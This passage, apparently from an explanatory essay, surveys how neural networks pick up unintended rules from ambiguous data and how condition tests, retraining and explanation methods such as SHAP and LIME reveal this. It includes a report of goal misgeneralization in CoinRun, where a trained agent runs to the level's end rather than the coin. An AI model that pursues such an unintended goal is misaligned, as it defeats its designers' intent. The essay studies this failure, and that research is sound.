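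The researchers trained a simple classifier to read each feature from the networks' internal activity, rather than testing the networks on pictures with conflicting features. The classifier could read one of the two predictive features much better than the other. This shows which information a network keeps, but a network can keep information it doesn't use. The same feature was also easier to read from a network before any training, which suggests that part of the preference is present from the start.

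Another of their experiments did test which feature the network used. Each input had 32 binary digits. The first 16 contained an easy feature, which a single layer of a network can detect, and the other 16 contained a hard one based on exclusive-or. Networks trained on 256 examples relied more on the easy feature even when it predicted the label correctly only 80 percent of the time and the hard feature did so 90 percent of the time. A network can therefore favor an easy rival rule that fits the training data less well than the intended rule. This may help explain why networks have so much trouble with the distance condition of the welfare benefit, which is also an exclusive-or.

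### The coin at the end of the level

The same ambiguity can affect an agent, a model that chooses actions rather than labels. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts in an environment, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward.

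When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but usually went past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one the reward was meant to teach.

Placing the coin at random does not make every level a clean test, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level still collected it in 59.13 percent of the test levels, although it did not seek it out. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50 percent, and the difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. Langosco and colleagues allowed for accidental collection by calculating how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*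 (2025) scores its agents under both the intended goal and the rival goal on levels that distinguish the two. A low score under the intended goal and a high score under the rival shows that the agent is competently pursuing the rival goal and is not just confused.

A little variety in the training levels was enough to change the outcome. The agent did much better at finding the coin when the coin's position was random in just 2 percent of the levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. In a similar game, where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, the agent needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained it with the cheese in a region around the top right corner, and it kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

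They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Hermann and Lampinen found the same preference for colour over shape with pictures, although their task and training method were different.

### Why simple rules often win

In many of these experiments, the winning rule seems the simpler of the two. Researchers call the tendency to learn such rules simplicity bias. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a way to predict when it will favour the wrong rule. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, which consists of a description of the rule and the corrections for cases that the rule predicts badly:

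total length = L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training cases, and D is the average number of extra bits per case for corrections. If the intended rule is longer but more accurate, it gives the shorter total once N exceeds

(L of intended rule − L of rival) / (D of rival − D of intended rule).

Suppose the intended rule takes 400 bits more than the rival and is always right, while the rival is wrong on 1 percent of the training cases. Correcting the rival costs about 0.081 bits per case, so the intended rule wins after about 5,000 cases. If the rival is wrong on only 0.1 percent, it takes about 35,000. If both rules fit every case, the corrections cost the same and no amount of data favours the longer rule. (The formula for N is our rearrangement, and the example is our own arithmetic.)

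Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where the digit's shape, its colour and a small watermark each helped predict the label. They varied how reliable and how complex these features were, and trained networks on datasets of different sizes. The dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes the theory predicted. The theory may also explain why RoBERTa needed fewer disambiguating sentences after more pretraining, since a model that has already learned about verb forms needs fewer additional bits to describe a rule that uses them.

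More data did not always help, however. The watermarks predicted the label better than the shape did, but a network had to learn many different patterns to use them. A preference for simple rules kept networks using the shape until they had enough data to switch to the watermarks, which would be useless in a new setting with other watermarks.

In this theory, a simple rule is one that this kind of network learns easily, because the researchers estimate a rule's length from how quickly a network learns it. People may judge simplicity differently. They might call the distance condition simple, for example, because it takes one sentence to state. The preference for simple rules also depends on details of the network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) points to evidence that changing the activation function, the fixed function that each node applies to its sum, can strengthen or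 weaken this preference.

A preference for simplicity does not guarantee that a model learns the intended rule either. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reviews attempts to explain why networks that fit their training data perfectly often do well on new cases. Classical learning theory has a proof that connects the simplicity of a whole class of models to good results on new data, but the newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the individual model, for which there is no such proof.

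There is little evidence on whether larger models favour simple rules more strongly. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) states that larger networks often favour simple solutions even though they could represent complex ones, but only when discussing other work. The RoBERTa experiments don't settle the question either, because the researchers chose the model size separately for each amount of text. Measuring the effect of size would require training models of several sizes on the same ambiguous data.

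### Whether either rule is the correct one

If two rules fit all the training data, one can object that neither is the correct one. The agent that went to the yellow gem had been rewarded only for reaching yellow lines. Nothing in its training made shape more important than colour, so it is hard to say what the agent did wrong.

The objection is right about the learner. Warstadt and colleagues remark that neural networks "are not mind readers", and McCoy and colleagues' networks learned either question rule when the data supported it. But whether a model has learned the right rule depends on what the designer intended. Langosco and colleagues accordingly count the agent's choice of the yellow gem as goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. If the designer had wanted yellow objects, the same behaviour would have been a success.

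A network trained on the 982 cases where the two readings of article 6:162 agree could adopt the literal reading without contradicting a single example. It would then deny compensation in 42 kinds of case where the intended rule grants it. These denials are mistakes under Dutch legal doctrine, but nothing in the training data shows that they are. The designer therefore has to put the missing information into the training data or the learner.

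### Rivals that nobody listed

The test compares only the rules that the designer thought of. In a domain as small as tort law, running the network on all 1,024 cases would reveal any other rule, but in larger domains a model can agree with the intended rule on every test case and still follow a rule that nobody considered.

A network could, for example, turn "The dogs that don't bark do sleep" into the right question without distinguishing the main clause from the relative clause. It could skip any auxiliary directly after "that" and move the next one to the front. A sentence like "The dogs that the cats don't like do sleep" would expose this rule, because "don't" follows "cats" and the network would move it instead of "do". But a researcher will include such sentences only after thinking of the rule, or by varying the test sentences widely enough to include them by chance.

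Langosco and colleagues tested another rival for CoinRun. The coin was always next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which supports "go to the right". But the agent's critic, a component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, so two parts of the same system had learned different rivals.

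A model may also follow a mixture of rules. Marty and colleagues' theory predicts a sudden switch from one feature to another, but their networks switched gradually and used both features when the amount of data was near the switching point. If a network follows the intended rule on 60 percent of the test cases, the researcher should check whether the other 40 percent have something in common, such as a particular auxiliary or an unusually long relative clause. Listing each network's score separately also helps, because ten networks that all mix the rules can have the same average as six that follow the intended rule and four that follow the rival.

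## Changing the training data when a condition was missed

A network that has missed a condition can often learn it from the same number of training cases if the researcher chooses different ones. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, make this the fourth step of their method. The researcher uses the results of the condition tests to design a new training set and trains the model again. For a network that accepts everyone whatever their distance from the hospital, this could work as follows:

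1. Count the training cases that could have taught the network the condition. In a multiple-failure set of 2,400 cases, only about one claimant fails on distance alone.
2. Add more such cases, or substitute them for others to keep the set the same size.
3. Train a new network from scratch with the same settings, so that the data are the only systematic difference.
4. Generate new test cases with a different random seed and repeat every test, including those that the old network passed, because a correction can cause new faults.

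### Retraining on single-failure sets

Bench-Capon replaced the whole training set with a single-failure set of the same size. Steging and colleagues repeated this in 2021 with 2,400 and with 50,000 cases. The table gives the range across their networks, in percent:

| Single-failure training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 (1993) | 99.00–99.25 | 97.91–98.08 | curves only | curves only |
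| 2,400 (2021) | 93.95–96.13 | 86.34–90.51 | 83.81–86.40 | 74.57–85.77 |
| 50,000 (2021) | 98.95–99.64 | 97.50–98.53 | 96.72–98.51 | 95.73–97.17 |

The 1993 row covers only the networks with one and two hidden layers. The one with three never got much above 80 percent.

For the other two, the single-failure scores rose from below 77 percent to about 98, while ordinary accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points. But the age curve was still wrong. Bench-Capon found that women now qualified at 45 and men at 50, which is the right five-year difference but 15 years too early for both. At 40 miles the retrained network accepted both in-patients and out-patients, although out-patients should qualify only from 50.

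A model can score 98 percent and still have such a fault. A model that used 45 and 50 as the pensionable ages and made no other mistakes would wrongly accept 24 percent of the claimants who fail on age. These claimants make up one twelfth of a single-failure set, so the model would score 98.0 percent (our own arithmetic, using the ranges published later). The researcher therefore has to plot the curves again after retraining.

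In the 2021 experiment, 2,400 single-failure cases improved the networks less, and ordinary accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points. The old networks had mainly accepted too many people, and the correction probably replaced some of those mistakes with refusals of eligible people. When Rijsbosch ran the same experiment, the network with one hidden layer scored 96.1 percent on the ordinary test and almost exactly the same on the tests for the spouse and absence conditions. Half the cases in each test are eligible claimants, so the scores would match if the network rejected nearly all the ineligible claimants but also about 8 percent of the eligible ones (our own inference and arithmetic).

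The network with three hidden layers had the lowest ordinary score, 93.95 percent, with a standard deviation of 9 points over 50 runs. We calculate that these figures would result if two of the 50 networks gave everyone the same answer and the other 48 scored about 96 percent. Networks of this shape also failed to learn from the single-failure data in Rijsbosch's childcare benefit experiment, where they averaged 63.5 percent on the ordinary test. Such failures are at least easy to notice because they lower ordinary accuracy.

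With 50,000 single-failure cases, ordinary accuracy fell by less than one point. Steging and colleagues report that the mean age curves now turned at 60 for women and 65 for men, as the rule requires. In the childcare domain, the network with one hidden layer improved from 63 to 91 percent on the nationality condition and from 69 to 95 percent on the condition about hours and rates, while its ordinary score fell by half a point.

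The loss does not occur in every domain. In *Improving Rationales*, Steging and colleagues generated cases from a model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. Legal experts had written the model, which has 32 yes-or-no features grouped into five issues, and the verdict is "violation" only if all five issues are true. The researchers scored the networks with a correlation between their answers and the labels, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. These are averages over 100 runs with 5,000 training cases:

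| Non-violation cases in training | Ordinary test | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 | Issue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one or more issues false | 99.49 | 100.0 | 99.80 | 93.09 | 99.99 | 94.94 |
| exactly one issue false | 99.90 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.34 | 100.0 | 99.08 |

Issues 3 and 5, which have the most complex definitions, had the weakest results and improved the most. The ordinary score also rose slightly. Unlike the welfare benefit, this domain has no noise features or numeric thresholds, which may be why the correction did not lower the ordinary score.

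The gain was largest for small training sets. When the researchers reversed randomly chosen feature values but kept the labels, the single-failure data still gave the better ordinary score as long as they reversed less than about 30 percent of the values. When they marked feature values as unknown instead, the single-failure data stayed ahead until almost all the values were missing.

### Whether the condition or the data caused the failure

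A network might miss the age condition because the condition is too hard to learn or because too few training cases isolate it. The simplified benefit, which keeps only the age and distance conditions, helps distinguish these explanations. Networks learned both conditions of the simplified benefit from either kind of training set. They scored 98.0 to 99.1 percent on distance after single-failure training and 97.8 to 98.1 percent after multiple-failure training.

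Steging and colleagues explain the small difference by pointing out that a case in this domain can fail on at most two conditions, so the two kinds of set are much more alike than in the full benefit. The number of claimants who fail on age alone makes the same point (the counts are our own arithmetic):

| Training set | Claimants who fail on age alone | Age test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full benefit, 2,400 multiple-failure cases | 1 or 2 | 50–53 |
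| Full benefit, 50,000 multiple-failure cases | 29 | 60–65 |
| Full benefit, 2,400 single-failure cases | 200 | 84–86 |
| Full benefit, 50,000 single-failure cases | 4,167 | 97–99 |
| Simplified benefit, 50,000 multiple-failure cases | 6,250 | 99.7–99.9 |
| Simplified benefit, 50,000 single-failure cases | 12,500 | 99.6–99.8 |

The age scores follow the number of these claimants much more closely than they follow the size of the training set. In the third row, networks trained on 2,400 well-chosen cases learned more about age than networks trained on 50,000 ordinary ones. The distance scores show the same pattern.

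The simplified benefit removes the 52 noise features as well as four conditions, so it cannot separate the two effects on its own. But when Rijsbosch removed only the noise features, the single-failure score still stopped at about 85 percent. The fourth row is also strong evidence, since those networks were trained with all the noise features and all six conditions and still learned age almost completely. So I think the shortage of isolating cases was the main cause, and the difficulty of a condition affects how many of those cases a network needs.

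### Explaining individual mistakes to the learner

A researcher can also correct a model without redesigning the data. In argument-based machine learning, an expert explains why particular cases have their labels, and the program may only learn rules consistent with these explanations. *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* (Možina, Žabkar and colleagues, 2006) added this requirement to CN2, a standard program that learns if-then rules.

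Their introductory example is a bank that gave credit to Mrs Brown, who is rich and blond. In the small table of past decisions, "if blond, approve" fits every case. Suppose an expert adds that Mrs Brown got credit because she is rich. Any rule the program uses to account for her case must now mention being rich, so "if rich, approve" is allowed but "if blond, approve" is not. The expert only has to explain this one case, not state a general rule about credit.

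The researchers tested the method on a multiple-failure set of 2,400 welfare benefit cases, using 70 percent for training and the rest for testing. The co-authors who ran the program did not know the rule behind the data. Without explanations, CN2 found six rules for refusing a claim and decided 99 percent of the test cases correctly. Four of the rules covered age, capital, absence and the spouse condition correctly or almost correctly, and a fifth covered one pair of missed contributions. The sixth wrongly refused everyone over 89, and no rule covered distance.

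In each round that followed, the researchers split the training data at random ten times, learned rules from one part and tested them on the other, and picked the case that the rules most often got wrong. The expert explained that case, and the program learned new rules from all the training data. The expert first explained that the claimant had missed three particular contributions, and the program learned two more contribution rules. The expert next explained that an in-patient was too far away, and a rule about in-patients and distance replaced the false rule about people over 89.

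The cycle ended when the program classified every case in these internal tests correctly. The paper reports seven explained cases, but the steps it describes add up to six, as does Steging and colleagues' later summary. The program now had eleven rules and misclassified one of the 720 test cases. Its rules included both halves of the distance condition, with a threshold of 735 instead of the 750 used in these data.

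The contributions condition was still incomplete, despite a test score of 99.8 percent. A claimant can miss two or more of the five contributions in 26 combinations. The original rules caught 8 of these and the final rules caught 16 (our own arithmetic). Under the final rules, someone who missed only the first and third contributions would still get the benefit, and the one misclassified test case was of this kind. A condition test set for contributions would have revealed the ten combinations the final rules missed.

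None of the eleven rules mentions gender either. Možina and colleagues explain that every man in the data who was just too young also failed some other condition, so the program could classify all of them correctly without using gender. The expert is asked only about misclassified cases, and so was never asked about these men. The cycle can correct a fault only if the available data contain a case that exposes it.

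The researchers also tested the method with wrong labels. For a given share of the training cases, they replaced the label with a random one, which is wrong half the time. The explained cases kept their correct labels, and so did the test set. The table gives average accuracy over ten repetitions:

| Labels replaced at random | Labels actually wrong, about | CN2 alone | CN2 with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
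| 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 1% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 5% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| 20% | 10% | 88.7% | 92.0% |
| 40% | 20% | 83.3% | 85.0% |

The explanations helped at every level, and most at 20 percent, but both versions lost a lot of accuracy. The comparison does not include the rules that the program learned from the mislabelled data, so it is unclear whether those rules still included the explained conditions.

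### How much the researcher has to know

The most obvious objection is that correcting the training data requires the knowledge that the model was supposed to supply. To make a single-failure set, a program must deliberately satisfy five conditions and break the sixth. Anyone who can write that program could also write one that decides the claims directly. Steging and colleagues concede this for Article 6, saying that the experts' own model would outperform the networks in accuracy, soundness and ease of explanation. Bench-Capon had already observed that using such knowledge gives up the main attraction of neural networks, and that the work begins to resemble the cycle of generating, testing and refining rules in a conventional rule-based program.

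I think the objection is right for a domain with a complete written rule. But real domains usually fall between full knowledge and none, and Bench-Capon thought even a "nascent understanding" could help build training cases and judge the result. The argument-based experiment supports him, since half a dozen explanations were enough to add an approximate form of the whole distance condition. Možina and colleagues add that legal decisions usually come with a short justification, so the explanations may already exist. The program identifies the few, among thousands, that are worth reading.

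An expert could also take an accepted claim, change one fact, and say whether the person would still qualify. This produces cases similar to those in a single-failure set without requiring a complete statement of the rule. The expert still has to think of which facts to change, so a condition that nobody suspects would remain untested, as gender did.

### Keeping some tests back

Once a test has influenced the training data, a better score on it is weaker evidence that the model has learned the intended rule. In the Article 6 experiment, each issue test consists of cases in which the other four issues are true. The new training set has the same form, so the test cases resembled the retrained networks' training data more closely than the original networks'. Testing on new random cases prevents a network from succeeding by memory but does not remove this advantage. The small rise on the ordinary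 test is more independent evidence, because that test's non-violation cases usually fail on several issues and the new training set contained no such cases.

A test that covers every possible case is an exception, since a perfect score on it proves that the network computes the right function, however the researcher chose the training data. In larger domains, the researcher can decide before the first correction which tests to keep back, and run them only once, after the last retraining. The welfare benefit offers several possibilities:

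- **Conditions.** The researcher looks only at the age and distance tests while choosing the new data, and saves the other four. In Rijsbosch's experiment, the saved tests would have held a surprise. After single-failure training, the networks scored 93 percent on contributions but only 88 percent on capital, which Bench-Capon had expected to be the easier condition.
- **Values between the tested ones.** The usual age test skips the ages from 61 to 64, so the researcher can save them for a final test of the role of gender.
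- **Value ranges.** The researcher removes all women in their thirties from the training data and later checks that the network refuses them. Women in their twenties and forties remain in the data, so a network that has learned a single threshold should have no difficulty.
- **Combinations.** The researcher trains on 16 of the 26 ways to miss too many contributions and tests on the other ten. A network that has only learned particular combinations will fail.

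The remaining training data must still distinguish the intended rule from likely alternatives. If the researcher held out all men aged 60 to 64, the data would also fit a pensionable age of 60 for everyone. The final test would then show which of the two rules the network had learned, but a failure would provide little evidence about whether the correction worked.

A small domain may not have enough cases for both retraining and testing. Only 16 tort law cases fail on imputability alone, and the smaller training sets probably contained about four of them. Adding the other twelve might well repair the fault, but would leave no unseen cases of this kind to test the network on. Adding six and keeping six for testing would be a reasonable compromise. If the network then fails on those six and the researcher trains on them too, they can no longer provide independent evidence.

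## Checking explanations and internal structure against the known rule

Condition tests cover only the conditions the researcher has written down. People who want to understand a model usually have no such list, so they use an explanation method, a procedure meant to identify what a trained model's answers depend on. With real data, nobody can be certain that the resulting explanation is correct. If researchers generated the data from a known rule, they can check the explanation against that rule.

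The check has to distinguish whether the explanation is true of the model from whether the model follows the intended rule. Suppose the swimming pool's rule uses both age and badge, but its model looks only at the badge. The explanation "only the badge matters" is then true of the model, although it contradicts the rule. A researcher who judged explanations by whether they matched the rule would reject this one and accept "age and badge both matter", which is false of the model.

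When an explanation differs from the expected answer, either the explanation method or the model may be at fault (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023, *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*). One surprising explanation is not enough to tell which (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023).

Before checking an explanation against the known rule, researchers can confirm that the model computes the intended function, as Steging and colleagues could for the tort law networks that labelled all 1,024 cases correctly. If the model has not learned the rule, the explanation has to be checked against the model's own behaviour, for example by changing one input at a time and recording how the output changes.

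### How SHAP and LIME assign scores

The most common explanation methods are feature attribution methods, which score each feature's importance to an answer. Two of the best known are SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations).

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output. The case's features are revealed one at a time in random order, and at each step the model's output is averaged over the possible values of the features not yet revealed. A feature's score is the average change in this output when the feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders.

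LIME makes many variants of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum of the features to the outputs. The weights are the scores. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, write this as finding the weights v that minimise

average of π(z) × (f(z) − v·z)² + λ × R(v).

Here z is a variant, f(z) is the model's output for it, π(z) determines how much the variant counts, and λ × R(v) is a penalty on large weights. KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating SHAP scores, solves the same problem with no penalty and a specific π.

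SHAP scores depend only on the function the model computes and the reference cases used for averaging, so a researcher with a written rule can run SHAP on the rule to see what scores a perfect model would produce. This can prevent misreadings. For example, a claimant who has missed the first of her five contributions but paid the other four meets the condition, and paying the first as well would change nothing. Yet if we apply SHAP to the contributions condition alone, with every combination of payments equally likely, the missed contribution scores −0.16 and each paid one scores 0.24 (our own arithmetic). The missed contribution scores below zero because it matters while some of the others are still unknown.

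### Right features, wrong rule

In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* (2021), Steging, Renooij and Verheij used both methods on their welfare benefit networks. They already knew from the condition tests which networks had an unsound rationale, so they could check whether the explanations would have revealed it.

Their introductory example is an 84-year-old woman with the contributions just described, who visits an out-patient 74 miles away. A network trained on 50,000 multiple-failure cases correctly accepted her. Both methods gave high scores to most of the relevant features, but not to gender, patient type or distance, and the missed contribution counted against her.

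To measure each feature's overall influence, the researchers averaged the size of its SHAP score over 500 cases from a multiple-failure test set. They also inspected 120 LIME explanations, ten for each combination of network and training set, and these did not contradict the SHAP results.

SHAP and LIME showed the fault after training on 2,400 multiple-failure cases. Gender and patient type were missing from the 20 highest-ranked features, and distance scored about the same as the noise. After training on 50,000 such cases, patient type and distance both ranked high, but the network with one hidden layer scored only 64 percent on the distance test. The researchers write that SHAP and LIME alone could not have shown that this network's rationale was unsound. Patient type and distance also ranked high in networks trained on single-failure cases, which scored 86 and 97 percent on the same test.

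The distance condition shows why the scores could not distinguish these networks. Reduce it to two yes-or-no features, patient type and whether the hospital is near or far, with all four combinations equally common. Take an in-patient at a nearby hospital. With neither feature revealed, the rule's average output is 0.5. Revealing one feature leaves it at 0.5, and revealing the other raises it to 1. Whichever feature comes second gets the whole increase, so each scores 0.25 on average. The size of the scores is the same for the other three combinations, but rules that combine the features quite differently give the same averages:

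| Rule | Correct answers on the four combinations | Average size of score, patient type | Average size of score, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept near in-patients and far out-patients (intended) | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| accept only near in-patients | 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| accept everyone except near out-patients | 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| accept far in-patients and near out-patients | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

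(All figures are our own arithmetic.) A model that has the condition exactly backwards is indistinguishable from a perfect one in this summary.

The individual scores, which can be positive or negative, still contain some of the lost information. Under the intended rule, a short distance scores +0.25 for an in-patient and −0.25 for an out-patient. If the model accepts only near in-patients, a short distance scores positive for both patient types. Plotting the distance scores separately for each patient type would reveal the difference, but only to someone who already suspects that distance and patient type interact.

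The choice of cases also matters, because the researchers explained the network almost entirely on cases where its fault makes no difference to the correct answer. Of the 500 cases they explained, we would expect only about 0.2 to fail on distance alone.

Gender's low score doesn't show that the network uses gender correctly, though the researchers consider the score reasonable because gender rarely affects the outcome. By our own arithmetic, running SHAP on the written pensionable-age condition alone gives gender about a twentieth of the importance of age, while a model that uses 60 for everyone gives it none. A difference that small is easy to miss among the scores of 52 noise features.

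### Bench-Capon's inverted network

Bench-Capon had tried to derive rules from a network in 1993 by turning it around, so that the label became the input and the 64 features became the outputs. He trained the inverted network on the same kind of data and ranked the features by how far their outputs were from 0.5, the value he expected for a feature that tells us nothing. The last column gives the average value among eligible claimants, which we calculated from the ranges published later:

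| Feature, scaled from 0 to 1 | Output of the inverted network | Average among eligible claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 0.995 | 1 |
| Absent | 0.016 | 0 |
| Five contributions | 0.797 to 0.920 | 0.83 |
| Capital | 0.118 | 0.15 |
| Age | 0.779 | 0.81 |
| Noise features 8 and 16 | 0.776 and 0.720 | 0.50 |
| Gender (male = 1) | 0.354 | about 0.50 |
| Distance | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| In-patient status | 0.409 | about 0.50 |

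Bench-Capon found the ranking fairly encouraging, since most of the relevant features were at the top. He did not expect distance and patient type to appear, because a claimant can be eligible with any value of one, given the right value of the other. Eligible claimants include near in-patients and far out-patients in similar numbers, so both features average about 0.5. The method therefore cannot detect an exclusive-or even if the network has learned it perfectly.

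Another problem is that the inverted network describes the data and not the classifier. Steging and colleagues describe the method as inverting the trained network, but by Bench-Capon's own account he trained the inverted network on reversed data. A network that has to produce 64 features from the label alone can do little better than give the average for each label, and most of the outputs in the last column are close to the averages for eligible claimants. Age ranks ninth in Bench-Capon's list, for instance, although his classifiers with one and two hidden layers ignored it.

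The two noise features do not fit this pattern. Incomplete training of the inverted network seems a likelier cause than the spurious correlation Bench-Capon suspected, because among 1,200 eligible claimants each of 52 uniformly distributed noise features should average within about 0.03 of 0.5 (our own arithmetic).

### Explanation methods on generated pictures

Pictures allow larger comparisons because researchers can place the relevant pixels. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses generated pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, containing T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. In the exclusive-or task, both shapes appear in every picture, each either brighter or darker than the background. The label depends on whether one is brighter and the other darker, so neither shape is informative alone. The correct explanation highlights the pixels of both shapes.

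They tested sixteen explanation methods on correctly classified pictures and measured, among other things, how much of the total importance fell on the right pixels. Results varied so much between tasks and networks that they did not name a best method. Most methods did worse when neighbouring background pixels were correlated. A simple edge-detection filter outperformed nearly all of the methods in the exclusive-or task with correlated backgrounds and in a task where the shapes could move and rotate.

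The edge-detection filter does not use the model, so it cannot explain what the model does. Its score is a baseline, like that of a constant answer, for how well an explanation can do on the benchmark without any information about the model. A method that scores no better than the filter may only be detecting edges.

The blame problem also applies here. The networks scored 99.9 to 100 percent on the exclusive-or task, but a network could recognise a shape from a few of its pixels, and an explanation that highlighted only those pixels would correctly show what the network used. The researchers acknowledge this, and one of their measures does not penalise explanations for leaving out relevant pixels.

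Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether explanations respond to what a model has learned. They made three training collections from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. The watermark helped distinguish cats from dogs only in the first collection.

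Networks trained on the first collection clearly used the shortcut. Their AUROC, the probability that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat, fell from 0.92 on similar pictures to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with a balanced watermark scored 0.89 on both sets of pictures.

The researchers then applied five attribution methods to each test picture with and without the watermark. In all three groups of networks, the methods assigned much more importance to the watermark's area when the watermark was present. Its presence explained more than 45 percent of the variation in importance, compared with at most 3 percent for whether it had been informative in training. The methods even highlighted the watermark for networks trained without watermarks, and their results resembled those of an edge filter.

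Some of the highlighted watermarks may still be accurate explanations. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on pictures that had them, with an AUROC of 0.87 instead of 0.90, so the watermark did affect their outputs. But someone who saw the watermark highlighted could not have told which networks had learned the shortcut. This casts doubt on the inference in earlier work that a highlighted watermark reveals such a shortcut.

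### Which answer key is right

Researchers also disagree about what a correct explanation is when a feature helps a model without predicting the label. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. The model receives two features, X₂ and X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the label and X₂ is independent of Y. The best model adds the two features, which cancels X₂ and leaves exactly Y. X₂ is called a suppressor. It is not associated with the label, but the model needs it to remove a disturbance from X₁.

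Attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME assign importance to suppressors. Haufe and colleagues regard this as an error, because people who use explanations to check a model or make discoveries assume that a highlighted feature is related to the label. They therefore propose, as a minimum requirement, that a method assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the label.

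Gjølbye and colleagues extend the example to exclusive-or. The label depends on whether two hidden numbers s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, and the model sees

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d,

where d is a disturbance. The best model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. Its sensitivity to x₃ is x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃, which simplifies to s₁ − s₂ (our simplification) and is almost never zero. Methods that approximate the model locally by a weighted sum therefore give x₃ importance. The researchers' own method, PatternLocal, starts from those weights but scores each feature by how it varies together with the weighted sum in the surrounding data, and x₃ then gets zero.

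On the XAI-TRIS pictures, PatternLocal did much better than the other attribution methods on the exclusive-or and moving-shapes tasks, although edge filters matched or beat it on moving shapes with correlated backgrounds. The researchers tuned every method's settings by comparing its explanations with the known correct pixels. Nobody can do that on real data, so the results may not carry over.

A score of zero for x₃ is reasonable if the scores are meant to show which features are informative about the label, but wrong if they are meant to show which inputs affect the model. Changing x₃ while keeping x₁ and x₂ fixed changes the model's output.

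The requirement of Haufe and colleagues also works poorly for exclusive-or rules. Patient type by itself has almost no association with eligibility for the welfare benefit, so a method that strictly followed the requirement would have to ignore a feature that the intended rule uses. *XAI-TRIS* avoids this by also counting features used to construct the label.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the label from those that influence the model, and compare explanations with the latter. To measure that influence, they remove a part, such as the beak or the wings, from pictures of artificial birds and record how the model's output changes. The original bird benchmark includes birds with missing parts in its training data, so that the model is already trained on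 such pictures. Because the reference comes from the model, explanations can be checked even if the model has learned its task badly. They report significant limitations in the nine explanation methods they tested.

Even this key depends on how the input is changed. For tables of numbers, the researchers lower a feature by one small step. With a correct model of the welfare benefit, this method would assign no importance to the 84-year-old woman's age, capital or distance, since she would still qualify if she were a year younger, had a pound less capital or lived a mile closer. Setting her age to 20 instead would show that age matters. A benchmark therefore needs to specify how the input is changed as precisely as it specifies the rule.

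*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that needs neither an ideal explanation nor a measure of the model's sensitivity to its inputs. Such a framework would be useful for real data, where there is no known correct explanation. *Position* (2024) argues that several explanations of one decision may be equally valid, so comparing against a single reference explanation can be too strict.

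### Models that produce readable rules

When a learner produces written rules, those rules are the model. The researcher doesn't have to check whether they describe the model accurately, only whether they match the intended rule.

The association rules and HeRo's rules for the welfare data are of this kind. Anyone with the written rule can see that HeRo's rules leave out contributions. Accuracy would hardly have shown this, because a model that applies only the other five conditions scores 99.88 percent on a multiple-failure set (our own arithmetic). Steging and colleagues explain that the association rule method accepted only yes-or-no features, so the researchers first had to sort the numbers into groups, partly using knowledge that the program was supposed to find.

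Researchers can also extract a readable model from a trained network, in which case both questions return. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, did this for networks that read a string one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. Their method produces a finite automaton, a diagram with a limited number of states in which each symbol determines the move to the next state. It works as follows:

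1. A learning algorithm asks the network whether it accepts particular strings, and builds an automaton that gives the same answers.
2. The method divides the network's internal states into a small number of groups and compares the movement between these groups with the automaton.
3. If the two disagree about a string, the method runs that string through the network.
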